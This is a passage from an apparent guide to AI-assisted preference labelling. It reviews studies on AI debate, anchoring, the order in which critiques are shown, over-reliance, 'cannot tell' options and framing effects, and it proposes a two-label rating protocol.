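Raters comparing answers about vaccines or diets often have views on the subject already, whereas Michael's raters had almost none about the stories before a debate began. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether specific claims about the disease were true, gave their confidence, and then either followed a three-round debate or questioned a single adviser. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the adviser, and could cite reference sources. Experts had set the reference labels by checking the claims against scientific papers.

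Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser who defended a randomly chosen side. Debate's advantage over the single adviser was large among people with mainstream views (71.1% against about 56%) but smaller and not significant among sceptics (69.0% against 64.3%).

For mainstream participants, debate's advantage over a single adviser came almost entirely from fewer changes from right answers to wrong ones. About 15.5% of their answers changed from wrong to right with either kind of help, but only 8.6% changed from right to wrong after a debate, compared with 22.9% after help from one adviser. Debate was less effective at correcting firmly held errors. Among all participants who began with a wrong answer, it corrected 61.5% of those with low confidence and 33.3% of those with high confidence.

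The study recruited both COVID-19 sceptics and people with mainstream views, but it is a weaker test of prior beliefs than this suggests. Before the debates, sceptics were right 62.0% of the time and the mainstream group 64.2%, so people's general views on COVID-19 were a poor predictor of whether they would judge a particular claim correctly. The study also had no comparison group that only took more time to think, so some of the gain from debate may have come from reconsidering the claim.

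The single-adviser results also show how much these comparisons depend on the adviser being wrong half the time. Combining Rahman's subgroups gives separate accuracy figures for right and wrong advisers.

| What participants heard | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One adviser defending the right answer | 218 | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| One adviser defending the wrong answer | 230 | 60.9% | 37.4% |
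| Both sides | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |

The break-even calculation used earlier shows how often an adviser must be right to match the 70.1% from debate:

$$p = \frac{70.1 - 37.4}{83.9 - 37.4} \approx 0.70$$

By this estimate, an adviser that is right more than about 70% of the time would produce more accurate labels than a debate. The true threshold could be lower or higher, because people who know that an adviser is usually right will follow it more often, including when it is wrong. Still, an adviser good enough for a labelling task could easily exceed 70% on many kinds of pairs.

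### When the assistant is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), who also created FindTheFlaws, tested this more realistic situation in *Confirmation Bias*. They told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They say they know of no public test in which human raters did better with any such method than with a leading model that simply argued for the answer it preferred.

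Recchia and colleagues first reexamined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a model answered questions better than either people or the model alone. Bowman's team had attributed the improvement to strategies such as cross-examining the model. But on factual questions, correct answers followed shorter chats than wrong ones (4.5 turns on average, compared with 5.6), and accuracy was highest when participants hadn't chatted at all. Questions about long stories didn't show this pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that, on the factual questions, people answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. The pattern doesn't prove this, because harder questions may also have led to longer chats. If they are right, however, the method would stop helping once the model could answer every question its users could.

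In the paper's first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban. The model answered exactly three of the four correctly. All participants could question the model, and half first read its arguments for both answers. Final accuracy was 73% in that half and 69% in the other, a difference that was not statistically significant. Someone who always chose the model's answer would have scored 75%.

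The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports that participants who had read two-sided arguments were significantly more accurate on the questions the model got wrong ($p < 0.001$). They were also less inclined to follow the model in general. On average, the odds they gave its answer rose about threefold between their first and final judgments, compared with fivefold for the other group. Someone who started undecided would end up 74% sure of the model's answer instead of 83%.

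The gain comes from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated before a company relies on it. Each participant saw only one question that the model had got wrong, and the model switched to the right answer during some of the chats. Reading both arguments also made participants' stated probabilities less accurate overall. They were more hesitant about a model that was right three-quarters of the time, so some of their doubt was misplaced.

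The second experiment shows why a rater might need arguments for both sides, though it did not use them. Recchia's team paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each in the same four fields. They read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it.

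After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports existing beliefs. The research questions did little to counter it. Experts judged that, on average, only 39% of them would lead a non-expert towards the right answer when GPT-4 was wrong. Participants did gain less confidence in wrong answers than in right ones, but 20 minutes of checking was often not enough to correct a wrong first answer in an unfamiliar field.

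An argument for the other answer would give such a rater something specific to look up. If the first assistant says that a court would admit a piece of evidence, the second can name the rule that excludes it. Recchia's experiments don't test this, because participants who read both arguments could not search online, and those who could search read only one argument.

In the fact-checking study described earlier, *Human-AI Complementarity*, one display showed raters two opposing fact-checks, each with quotations, reasoning and a verdict. Raters did about as well with this display as without help, whether the assistant's usual verdict was right or wrong. A single fact-check with the same parts had caused over-reliance, so adding the opposing one appears to have removed both the harm and the benefit. The researchers suggest that raters may have ignored the fact-checks. Quotations and search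 results without any argument led to significantly higher accuracy than the two opposing fact-checks ($p = 0.003$).

### When both sides are worth reading

Reading both sides takes time that a company could use for other checks or more labels. Reading one of Khan's 900-word debates takes about four minutes at an ordinary speed, roughly half as long as Liu's developers spent on a whole code comparison.

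Debate is most likely to be worth the time when raters can't inspect the relevant material but the assistants can quote it. It also makes more sense when the assistant is often wrong, or when raters are likely to have already seen the assistant's preferred answer. When the assistant is nearly always right, requiring it to defend the worse response gives raters reasons to doubt good advice. If raters can check the sources, showing them evidence for both responses is safer than debate.

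A company can test this by randomly assigning response pairs to three groups: evidence alone, the same evidence with an argument for each response, and the same evidence with an argument only for the response the assistant prefers. Using the same evidence in every group avoids the problem with Khan's unaided comparison. The assistant chooses its side in the third group so that debate isn't compared with an adviser who is wrong half the time. The company should also record how long each label takes, since collecting more labels might be a cheaper way to get a small gain in accuracy.

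One turn is a sensible starting point because it is cheaper, and the evidence that replies help is weak. If the company uses several rounds, it should keep raters from stopping too soon. Michael's raters had stopped after the first round, before either side could answer the other, in a quarter of the debates they judged wrongly. In another 8%, they had stopped immediately after changing their minds. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both situations.

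### Keeping the contest fair

Raters can favour a response because its assistant wrote more. In Parrish and colleagues' first experiment, every ten extra words in an argument made raters about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, and every extra quotation added 4.2 points, even though the right answers did not have longer arguments. Khan's team limited each argument to 150 words and rejected drafts that fell outside a set range. A company should set the same limits on words and quotations for both sides, but shouldn't require an assistant to reach them, because a response may have only one serious advantage.

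Order is simpler to balance. The company can randomly choose which argument comes first and record the choice, then check whether the first one wins more often. Both opening arguments should appear at the same time. Michael's team held back each pair of openings until both were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay could have given them away.

Skill is harder to equalise, though using the same model, instructions and number of drafts for both sides removes the obvious differences. If the company uses two different models, it can have them argue each pair of responses twice, swapping sides the second time, and show the two versions to different raters. If model X's side wins 70% of the time in the first version and 50% in the second, its average is 60%. X is therefore the more persuasive model, and some labels will depend on which side it defended.

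Two copies of the same model may not argue equally well for both responses. The model might be better at defending writing like its own, just as a critic can find more faults in one model's responses than in another's. To check, the company can take pairs with reference labels and compare how often raters choose correctly when model X wrote the better response and when model Y did. If the two sets of pairs are equally difficult, but raters are right 85% of the time when X's response is better and 70% when Y's is, the debates probably favour X.

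Debate can also look more effective than it is if the model concedes when told to defend a wrong answer. Khan's team found that their models often did this, and the team therefore chose questions with plausible wrong answers to reduce the problem. A model that argues well for either side would be a harder test of debate, so the company should read a sample of the model's arguments for responses known to be worse, and repeat the trial whenever it changes the model.

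## Anchoring, and when in the task to show the critique

After deciding what to show its raters, a company has to decide when to show it. Suppose a rater opens the median pair and immediately reads that Response A fails on an empty list. The rater runs A on an empty list, confirms the failure and chooses B without checking whether B keeps the readings in time order. The critique has anchored the rater, who tested only for the flaw it mentioned.

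### How an early suggestion narrows the search

Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) write in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* that a suggested label changes how people choose a label. People shown a suggestion first decide whether it is correct, and consider other labels only if it seems wrong.

The shortcut works well when the suggestion is right. In their study, 21 students sorted tweets about pandemic measures into four categories, and the researchers compared some of the labels with experts' labels. Students working alone were right 71% of the time, and those who saw suggestions from a fixed model were right 91% of the time. But the model had trained on the tweets used for this check, so 97% of its suggestions for them were right. On tweets kept out of its training, 68% were right. The result therefore doesn't show how students would do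 with suggestions of ordinary quality.

A critique can also teach the rater something, such as the fact that `sort()` changes the original list. Learning and anchoring both produce flips, but researchers can separate them by having two groups read the same responses and critique in different orders. Both groups have the same information by the end, so learning alone would produce the same labels in each, and any difference between them comes from the order.

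Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, made this comparison with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. The majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists served as the reference label. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw it only after recording their own diagnosis. The difference is small, came mostly from findings that were not life-threatening, and is significant only at the study's lenient 10% threshold.

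Order can also affect opinions. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) asked 278 people how they felt about four products, a judgment with no right answer. Participants read a product description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and some actual reviews, in either order. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. In the study's statistical model, the summary moved ratings in its own direction by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and 0.4 points when it came after. A negative summary shown first had the largest effect, about 1.5 points, which matters for critiques because they consist of complaints. The reviews had a similar effect whether they came before or after the summary, so reading the source material could still change an opinion formed from the summary.

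For ratings on a scale, researchers often measure how far a person moves with a ratio called the weight of advice:

$$w = \frac{\text{final rating} - \text{first rating}}{\text{advice} - \text{first rating}}$$

If a rater first rates Response B at 6 out of 7, the critic rates it at 2, and the rater then settles on 4, the weight is $(4-6)/(2-6) = 0.5$. A weight of 0 means the rater ignored the critic, and a weight of 1 means the rater adopted the critic's score.

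*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a related model with 28 pathology experts. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate had almost as much weight in their final answers as their own earlier one, and its influence grew under time pressure. Accuracy improved overall, but in about 7% of cases experts abandoned a correct first estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI. Giving equal weight to two independent and equally accurate estimates is reasonable, so a weight near one half isn't by itself evidence of anchoring.

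A large change in someone's answer after AI advice isn't evidence that they learned from it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people ranked investments before and after AI advice. Those who disagreed most with the AI at the start moved furthest towards it, but rated its advice as less sound. They had further to move, which explains part of the pattern, but some people evidently changed their answers without being convinced.

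### Three possible orders

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) distinguishes AI-first tasks, in which people see the AI's recommendation before deciding, from human-first tasks, in which they make a provisional decision before seeing it. A company can also hide the critique until the labeler clicks a button.

| Order | What the company records | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique first | One label, made with the critique on screen | The least rater time | Raters check only what the critique mentions, and the company can't count flips |
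| Own label first, then revision | One label before the critique and one after | A second decision on every pair | Raters defend a first mistake, or rush the first label because they can revise it |
| Critique on request | One label, and whether and when the rater opened the critique | Reading time only when a rater asks | Raters who are confidently wrong don't ask, while others ask before thinking |

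Showing the critique first is the riskiest choice if the company wants raters to add their own judgment. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) gives a mathematical model in which an algorithm shortlists items and a person picks one. In the extreme case, where the person takes the algorithm's ranking as the truth, the two together are always less accurate than the algorithm alone, because the person adds mistakes but no independent information.

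If raters can open the critique with a button, they may do so almost every time, and the design can easily become one that shows the critique first. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let participants choose whether to consult an AI on six factual questions. In one experiment without incentives, participants asked for the AI's answer on an average of 5.4 of the six.

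### Deciding before seeing the advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether people rely less on wrong advice if they have to think before seeing it. Its 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then chose a replacement. The first step had a right answer, which a simulated AI gave 75% of the time. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own decision, click a button or wait 30 seconds.

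The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The figures for when the AI was right are approximate and follow from the other two columns.

| Condition | AI right | AI wrong | All meals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI | about 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | about 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Decide first, click or wait | about 67% | 27% | 57% |

The delays more than tripled people's accuracy on meals where the AI was wrong, but people working alone still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy barely changed because the delays also made people rely less on correct suggestions, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out. The three kinds of delay did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a button or a pause. Participants who liked and trusted the system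 more did worse when it was wrong, so raters' satisfaction is a poor guide to when to show the critique.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) found a more favourable trade-off among 240 trainee teachers. They chose a teaching plan and a rationale for each of 12 classroom scenarios, and a panel of experts set the reference answers. When the AI's recommendation was misleading, trainees who made their own judgment first were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the recommendation first. When the recommendation was correct, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%. The recommendation-first group did worse on misleading advice even though Yan had them reread each scenario before giving a final answer.

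Judging first therefore gained 16.2 points when the AI was wrong and lost 1.0 when it was right. With those figures, it produces more accurate answers unless the AI is right more than about 94% of the time. That threshold is very uncertain because the study could not measure such a small loss precisely. If the true loss were five points, roughly what Buçinca's figures imply, the threshold would be 76%.

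This protection does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three measures of this kind failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses another experiment and concludes that deciding first can improve how people use an AI without helping them recognise when its judgment is better than their own.

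### When the first label becomes the anchor

Raters can find their own first label as hard to abandon as a suggestion. In Fogliato's study, radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's changed only 5% of the diagnoses that disagreed with it. The AI was right on 94% of findings and these radiologists on 90%, so the AI must have been right in most of the disagreements, and the radiologists mostly kept their mistakes. This may be partly because each X-ray had 33 findings, which made going back over them tedious. Diagnosing first did not measurably slow the work. Radiologists who did so averaged 189 seconds per image and the others averaged 191, though times varied widely.

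People can also give up a correct first judgment. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people read witness testimony and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. In one of three cases, the AI's assessment contradicted what the testimony clearly suggested. Among participants who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66.2% agreed with the testimony at first and 43.2% did afterward. Among those who saw the AI's assessment first, 36.8% agreed with the testimony in their final judgment.

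Few participants adopted the wrong assessment outright. The reported counts imply that 43% of the judge-first group ended on the middle option, a medium probability of guilt. A wrong critique could similarly turn clear preferences into ties, which a company would miss if it counted only reversals from A to B.

Raters may be too reluctant or too quick to change their first label, so the company needs to keep both that label and the one given after the critique. Only the first is certain to be free of the critique's influence.

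### Making it equally easy to keep or change a label

Raters also change fewer labels when changing them takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that they believed an AI had extracted from company emissions reports. Each figure was objectively right or wrong. Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, and they changed fewer figures. They left more errors uncorrected but also changed fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy was about the same (68% with the extra typing and 66% without).

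Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, and neither did making the first three figures all right or all wrong. The type of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of mistyped figures but 31% of errors they could recognise only by applying the task's rules. Raters may likewise notice when a critique misquotes a line of code more often than when it misapplies the user's instruction.

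Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or sex did, and sceptics were more accurate than participants who viewed AI favourably. But a company may not recruit many sceptics, because participants recruited without the attitude survey, as a company's raters usually would be, performed much like those who viewed AI favourably.

A labelling task that asks raters for an explanation only when they change their minds would discourage changes in the same way as the extra typing. Asking for an explanation every time removes this incentive to keep the first answer.

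### Why error marks seemed safer in translation

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) found in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* that suggestions shown from the start did little apparent harm. Professional translators marked errors in machine translations from English to German and scored each short passage from 0 to 100, judging one translation at a time rather than choosing between two. In the assisted version, a system based on GPT-4 had already marked possible errors, and translators could delete, change or add marks.

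With AI help, translators' time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds. Their time per passage fell only from 58 to 52 seconds, because they ended up with more than three times as many marks. They showed little sign of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestions uncritically, and edited the AI's marks as much at the end of the task as at the start. The researchers also planted nonsense phrases that the AI left unmarked. Translators marked 71% of these with AI help and 56% without it.

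Several features probably made the task safer. The system was designed to mark too much, so translators mainly had to delete false alarms rather than search for missed errors. Each mark pointed to specific words that a professional could check by reading. The AI gave no overall score, so translators couldn't simply adopt its conclusion. The planted phrases may also have kept them alert, since they accepted 84% of the AI's marks in the text just before a planted phrase and 73% just after. The study did not test these features separately.

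The evidence of safety also has gaps. All the planted errors were ones the AI had missed, so they didn't test whether translators accepted false marks. Unaided translators marked 0.45 errors per passage, while assisted translators marked 1.63, close to the AI's 1.51. The assisted translators may have caught real errors that the unaided translators overlooked, or they may have accepted the AI's false marks.

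They also gave lower scores on average, 76.7 compared with 81.8. This wouldn't affect a preference label if both responses' scores fell equally, but Zouhar and colleagues warn of a bias towards translations by GPT-4, the model that generated the marks. Unaided translators scored the original translation above the copy with a nonsense phrase in 86% of cases, while assisted translators did so in 76%. This comparison is the closest to a preference label. Pre-filled marks may therefore suit finding errors better than choosing between responses.

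### Giving raters a "cannot tell" option

AI advice can also make people stop admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 people, asking them about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Every question had a right answer, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their AI almost always got wrong.

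Participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in the first experiment, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. The drop was just as large when the AI's answer appeared automatically. In the conditions without incentives, participants with AI answered correctly only 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those without it. Yet in the experiment that measured confidence, participants with AI had an average confidence of 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for those without it.

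Three experiments tested an incentive in which participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the second, which reminded participants of the payments at every question, the incentive reduced requests for AI help from 5.3 to 4.5 of the six questions and raised accuracy from 11% to 16%. But participants with AI still declined only 8% of the questions, up from 2% without the incentive, while those without AI declined 41%. Because the advice was nearly always wrong, the experiments don't show how much less often people would decline if the AI were reliable, when declining somewhat less would be sensible.

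A similar effect on preference labels could lead uncertain raters to make the same mistake. Suppose 100 raters judge a pair in which A is better: 45 prefer A, 15 prefer B, and 40 can't tell. If the uncertain raters can say so, A gets 75% of the recorded preferences. If they must choose, and a wrong critique persuades 34 of them to pick B while the other six pick A, A's share falls to 51%.

Raters should have a "cannot tell" option before they see the critique. It should be separate from "about equal", because a rater who doesn't understand the code can't judge whether two functions are equally good. The company can send pairs marked "cannot tell" to someone with the right expertise.

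The payments in the film experiments would not encourage raters to use this option. A blind guess between two responses is right half the time, so equal rewards and penalties cancel out. If a right label earns one unit, a wrong one costs $c$ and "cannot tell" earns nothing, a rater does better by choosing "cannot tell" when the chance of being right is below

$$\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 3$, the threshold is 75%. The company can apply this rule only to pairs with reference labels, but it doesn't have to tell raters which pairs those are.

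### A two-label protocol

The following procedure records an independent judgment and then gives raters a fair chance to improve it.

1. **First label.** The rater reads the request and both responses, then chooses A, B, "about equal" or "cannot tell", and notes how confident the choice is. The software saves this label permanently before showing any AI output.
2. **Critique.** On a randomly chosen share of pairs, the rater sees faults and evidence for both responses, without a verdict. On the rest, the rater gets only a request to reread the responses, which shows how many labels change without a critique. The company shouldn't show critiques only when the critic disagrees with the rater, or raters will learn that seeing one means they were wrong.
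3. **Second label.** The rater chooses again from the same four options, with none selected in advance. Keeping a label takes as many clicks as changing it.
4. **Reason.** The rater gives a short reason whether or not the label changed. Options could include "I confirmed a fault I had missed", "I now weigh a known fault differently", "I noticed something on rereading" and "Nothing changed my mind". A rater who confirmed a fault also names the line or test that showed it. People can sincerely defend choices they never made, as Wu's swapped responses showed, so the company should check a sample of these reasons against the responses.
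5. **Occasional wrong critiques.** Some critiques contain a false fault, and others leave out the fault that should decide the choice. The company scores both labels on these pairs, as with other planted errors, and looks for moves to "about equal" as well as reversals. If raters rarely change a wrong first label after a correct critique, they are probably defending it. If they often abandon a right one after a wrong critique, deciding first isn't protecting them enough.

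## Labels that have no reference answer

A company can plant wrong critiques only on pairs where it knows which response is better. On many pairs it can't know, because the choice depends on tone, taste or values. For example, a user writes that they have failed their driving test for the third time and asks what to do next. Response A is warm. It acknowledges that this must be disappointing, mentions that many good drivers needed several attempts, and suggests practising and booking again soon. Response B is precise but offers no sympathy. It gives the waiting period before a new test, explains how to book one and lists the faults that examiners mark most often. Both responses are accurate, and two raters who read them carefully and understand the request can still choose differently.

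### What the company can no longer measure

To calculate $q_1$ and $q_0$, the company sorts pairs by whether the critic's verdict matches the reference label. The driving-test pair has no reference label, so a critic that favours A is neither right nor wrong, and a flip from B to A is neither a correction nor over-reliance. The company can still count flips, note their direction, and measure how often raters agree with the critic and with each other, but none of these figures shows whether the labels got better.

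Using the majority view of unaided raters as the reference label rewards critiques for pushing raters the way most of them already leaned. In an invented trial, 55% of unaided raters prefer response A to response B. A second group reads a tone critique, which says that B ignores the user's disappointment, and 70% of them prefer A. A third group reads a precision critique, which says that A doesn't tell the user how soon they can retake the test, and 40% of them prefer A. Both critiques are true, but scored against the unaided majority, the tone critique raises accuracy from 55% to 70% and the precision critique lowers it to 40%.

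Agreement among raters is misleading in a different way. If a share $a$ of raters prefers A, the chance that two randomly chosen raters agree is

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

In the invented trial, raters agree 50.5% of the time without a critique, 58% with the tone critique and 52% with the precision critique. Both critiques raise agreement, even though they produce opposite majorities. Agreement rises here because raters have read the same critique, whereas high agreement usually suggests that they have noticed the same thing in the responses.

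AI judges show a similar effect. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) had three leading models score the same outputs and found that sharing only the structure of a scoring guide restored 62% of their total agreement. When the researchers added expert knowledge to the guides, agreement rose in fields with established standards, such as education, and fell in subjective ones.

### When raters review a model's suggestions

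*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this problem with human raters. The researchers recruited 410 people to label excerpts from recorded community conversations. Most of the work used 200 excerpts about health and vaccine decisions in New York during the pandemic, with 20 possible labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each excerpt, and the researchers kept the labels that at least three chose. Like preference labelling, the task had several defensible answers, although raters interpreted a text instead of choosing between two responses.

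One group worked without help. Three others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, one group as a list, one as a list marked as coming from AI, and one already highlighted on the answer form. The majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% without suggestions and by 81 to 87% with them, depending on the display. For labels that all five people chose, the overlap rose from 8% to 38% with the highlighted form.

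GPT-4's suggestions didn't save time. People spent an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. Those who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the unaided group, so they were still paying attention. But the researchers built these checks from labels that nearly everyone agreed on, so the checks don't show how carefully people judged the ambiguous excerpts.

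The suggestions also changed how common one motive for vaccination seemed among New Yorkers. Unaided raters applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to four excerpts, making it the rarest personal motive. Raters who saw GPT-4's list applied it to 19, which tied it for second most common. The unaided raters may have overlooked people who mentioned data, or GPT-4 may have applied the label more loosely than people do. Schroeder and colleagues point out that a model may use the same label for a different concept, and that raters who accept its suggestions adopt that concept.

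The researchers then used the labels to grade the models by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1, tested the same way with its own suggestions, went from 0.44 to 0.79. Neither model's own labels had changed between the two comparisons. A company would make the same mistake if it used assisted preference labels to evaluate the critic that had helped produce them. If the critic's verdict matches 60% of unaided labels and 80% of assisted ones, the extra 20 points measure its influence on the raters.

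An earlier study, *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), found a similar pull toward AI suggestions among experts. Four policy specialists assigned topics to paragraphs from interviews about AI policy in India. Each labelled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's suggestions. Their average agreement with GPT-4, corrected for chance, was 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. They also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, unlike Schroeder's raters. The interviews were about an hour long, so suggestions could save more reading, but with only four specialists, the difference in speed could have other causes. The increase in agreement is more convincing because it appeared for all four specialists and all four interviews.

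Before this, the four specialists had drawn up the list of topics. The two who worked without suggestions agreed on 27 topics. The two who started from GPT-4's list ended up with 12, because they mostly merged or deleted its topics instead of adding their own. All four then met and settled on a final list of 20 topics, five of which GPT-4 had missed. One of the five was policing and surveillance, which the specialists insisted on keeping even though it took up little of the interviews. A critique could narrow a preference judgment in the same way. If it discusses only tone and precision, a rater may not think to ask whether either reply is patronising.

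### The few tests on preference pairs

Few experiments have tested AI help on preference pairs, and most of those scored the results against earlier human labels. Shi's study used the original user's choice as the reference label. That choice is a reasonable guide to what that user wanted, but another user could have preferred the other reply.

The closest test with a positive result is *DxHF* (2025), which used GPT-4 to break both responses into short claims. Another model ranks the claims by relevance to the user's request, and the interface shows the less relevant ones in lighter grey. Lines connect similar claims in the two responses. The interface shows no criticism or verdict. In the study, 160 people chose the more helpful of two responses, five times with this interface and five times with an ordinary one. Their choices matched the labels in a public dataset 66.3% of the time with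 the new interface and 61.6% with the ordinary one. Each choice took an average of 18 seconds longer with the new interface.

The researchers call this match "accuracy", but it only shows that people chose more like the dataset's earlier raters. They may have read more carefully, or the interface may have drawn their attention to the qualities those raters had cared about. The researchers also found that choices became less varied, and they acknowledged that the model picking the highlights could introduce a bias. For the driving-test pair, such an interface might favour B, because a list of rules contains far more separate claims than an expression of sympathy.

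*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared several ways of labelling preference pairs, including people working alone and people guiding a language model, and reported results separately for pairs its developers considered objective and those they considered subjective. People guiding a model matched the original human labels on 87% of the objective pairs and 77% of the subjective ones, more than people working alone did. A closer match probably means fewer mistakes on the objective pairs, but on the subjective pairs it means only that the new labels resemble the old ones.

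Other experiments show that preference labels can change even when the options being compared stay the same. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) randomly assigned people different training or question wording before they chose between two paths, and Wu cites it as evidence that simple changes in wording or display shift preferences. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) shifted people's preferences between examples of an AI agent's behaviour by changing what they believed the agent could do. Neither experiment used critiques or chatbot replies. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned raters different true critiques of the same two replies and compared their choices.

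### Preferences that raters form on the spot

Comparing assisted labels with unaided ones is most informative if the unaided label records a preference the rater already had. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that it often doesn't. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. These answers, called non-attitudes, contain no information about the person's values. The research also shows that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations are on their minds. A constructed preference contains some information about the person's values, but could be different on another day.

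To look for such answers, they examined two public datasets of scores out of 100 that people had given without AI help. In one of them, PRISM, people scored chatbot responses. The researchers found 683 cases in which the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 19.9% of them the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with the same short greeting three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another person twice saw the same neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, and scored it 87 one time and 54 the other. That answer can seem balanced or evasive, and the researchers suggest that the score depended on which quality the person had in mind.

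The researchers sorted 44 cases in which identical exchanges received inconsistent scores, and classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These counts don't show how common either type is in the dataset, because the researchers selected only cases where the scores differed widely. They also inferred the type largely from the content, assuming that nobody has a real preference about a routine greeting.

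In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were, with a maximum score of 100. Some requests meant the same thing in different words. The same person's scores for two such requests were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave a score of 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and a score of 0 to an equivalent request in more technical language.

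These inconsistencies don't simply average out. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half, and for 18.6% of requests, removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's view of whether the request was harmful. The consistent raters weren't necessarily right, though. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering by consistency may remove lenient raters as well as careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

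They also warn that repeating a question can't detect every problem. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply that meaning consistently. In the driving-test pair, these two raters would choose different replies even though they agree on how warm and how precise each one is. A critique about tone could change the first rater's label by suggesting a different meaning of "helpful", without teaching that rater anything about the replies.

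### A test for framing

The invented trial can test how much labels depend on which quality a critique stresses. The company randomly assigns raters to get no critique, a true critique about tone, or a true critique about precision. The two critiques should be equally long and describe faults that raters can easily confirm, so that neither sways raters more because it is better written or harder to check. The company decides in advance which response each critique favours.

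The result to report is the difference between the two critique groups, $70 - 40 = 30$ percentage points. Because raters were assigned to critiques at random, this difference implies that at least 30% of them would give a different label depending on which critique they read. The true share could be higher, since some raters may react against a critique and cancel out others who follow it. With 200 raters in each group, the margin of error is about nine points. Few companies would pay for that many labels on one pair, but a company could instead use a few raters per group on each of several hundred pairs and average the differences.

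The 30-point difference measures how much the labels depend on framing, not how many are wrong. Both critiques are true, and the unaided 55% isn't a correct value to judge the other groups against. It only shows how raters weigh warmth against precision when nobody mentions either. On the median function, a similar difference would reveal errors, because one of the two choices is wrong. Running the test on some pairs with reference labels therefore gives a useful comparison. If framing moves labels by five points on those pairs and by 30 on pairs about tone, the company knows that its critic can sway labels more on tone.

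After raters make their overall choice, the company can learn how a critique works by asking them which reply is warmer and which is more precise. If the tone critique changes the answers about warmth, it has changed how raters see the replies. If nearly everyone in every group says that A is warmer and B more precise, the critique has changed how much raters value those qualities. Asking these questions before the overall choice would draw attention to both qualities and spoil the comparison.

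### Did the critique reveal a reason or choose it?

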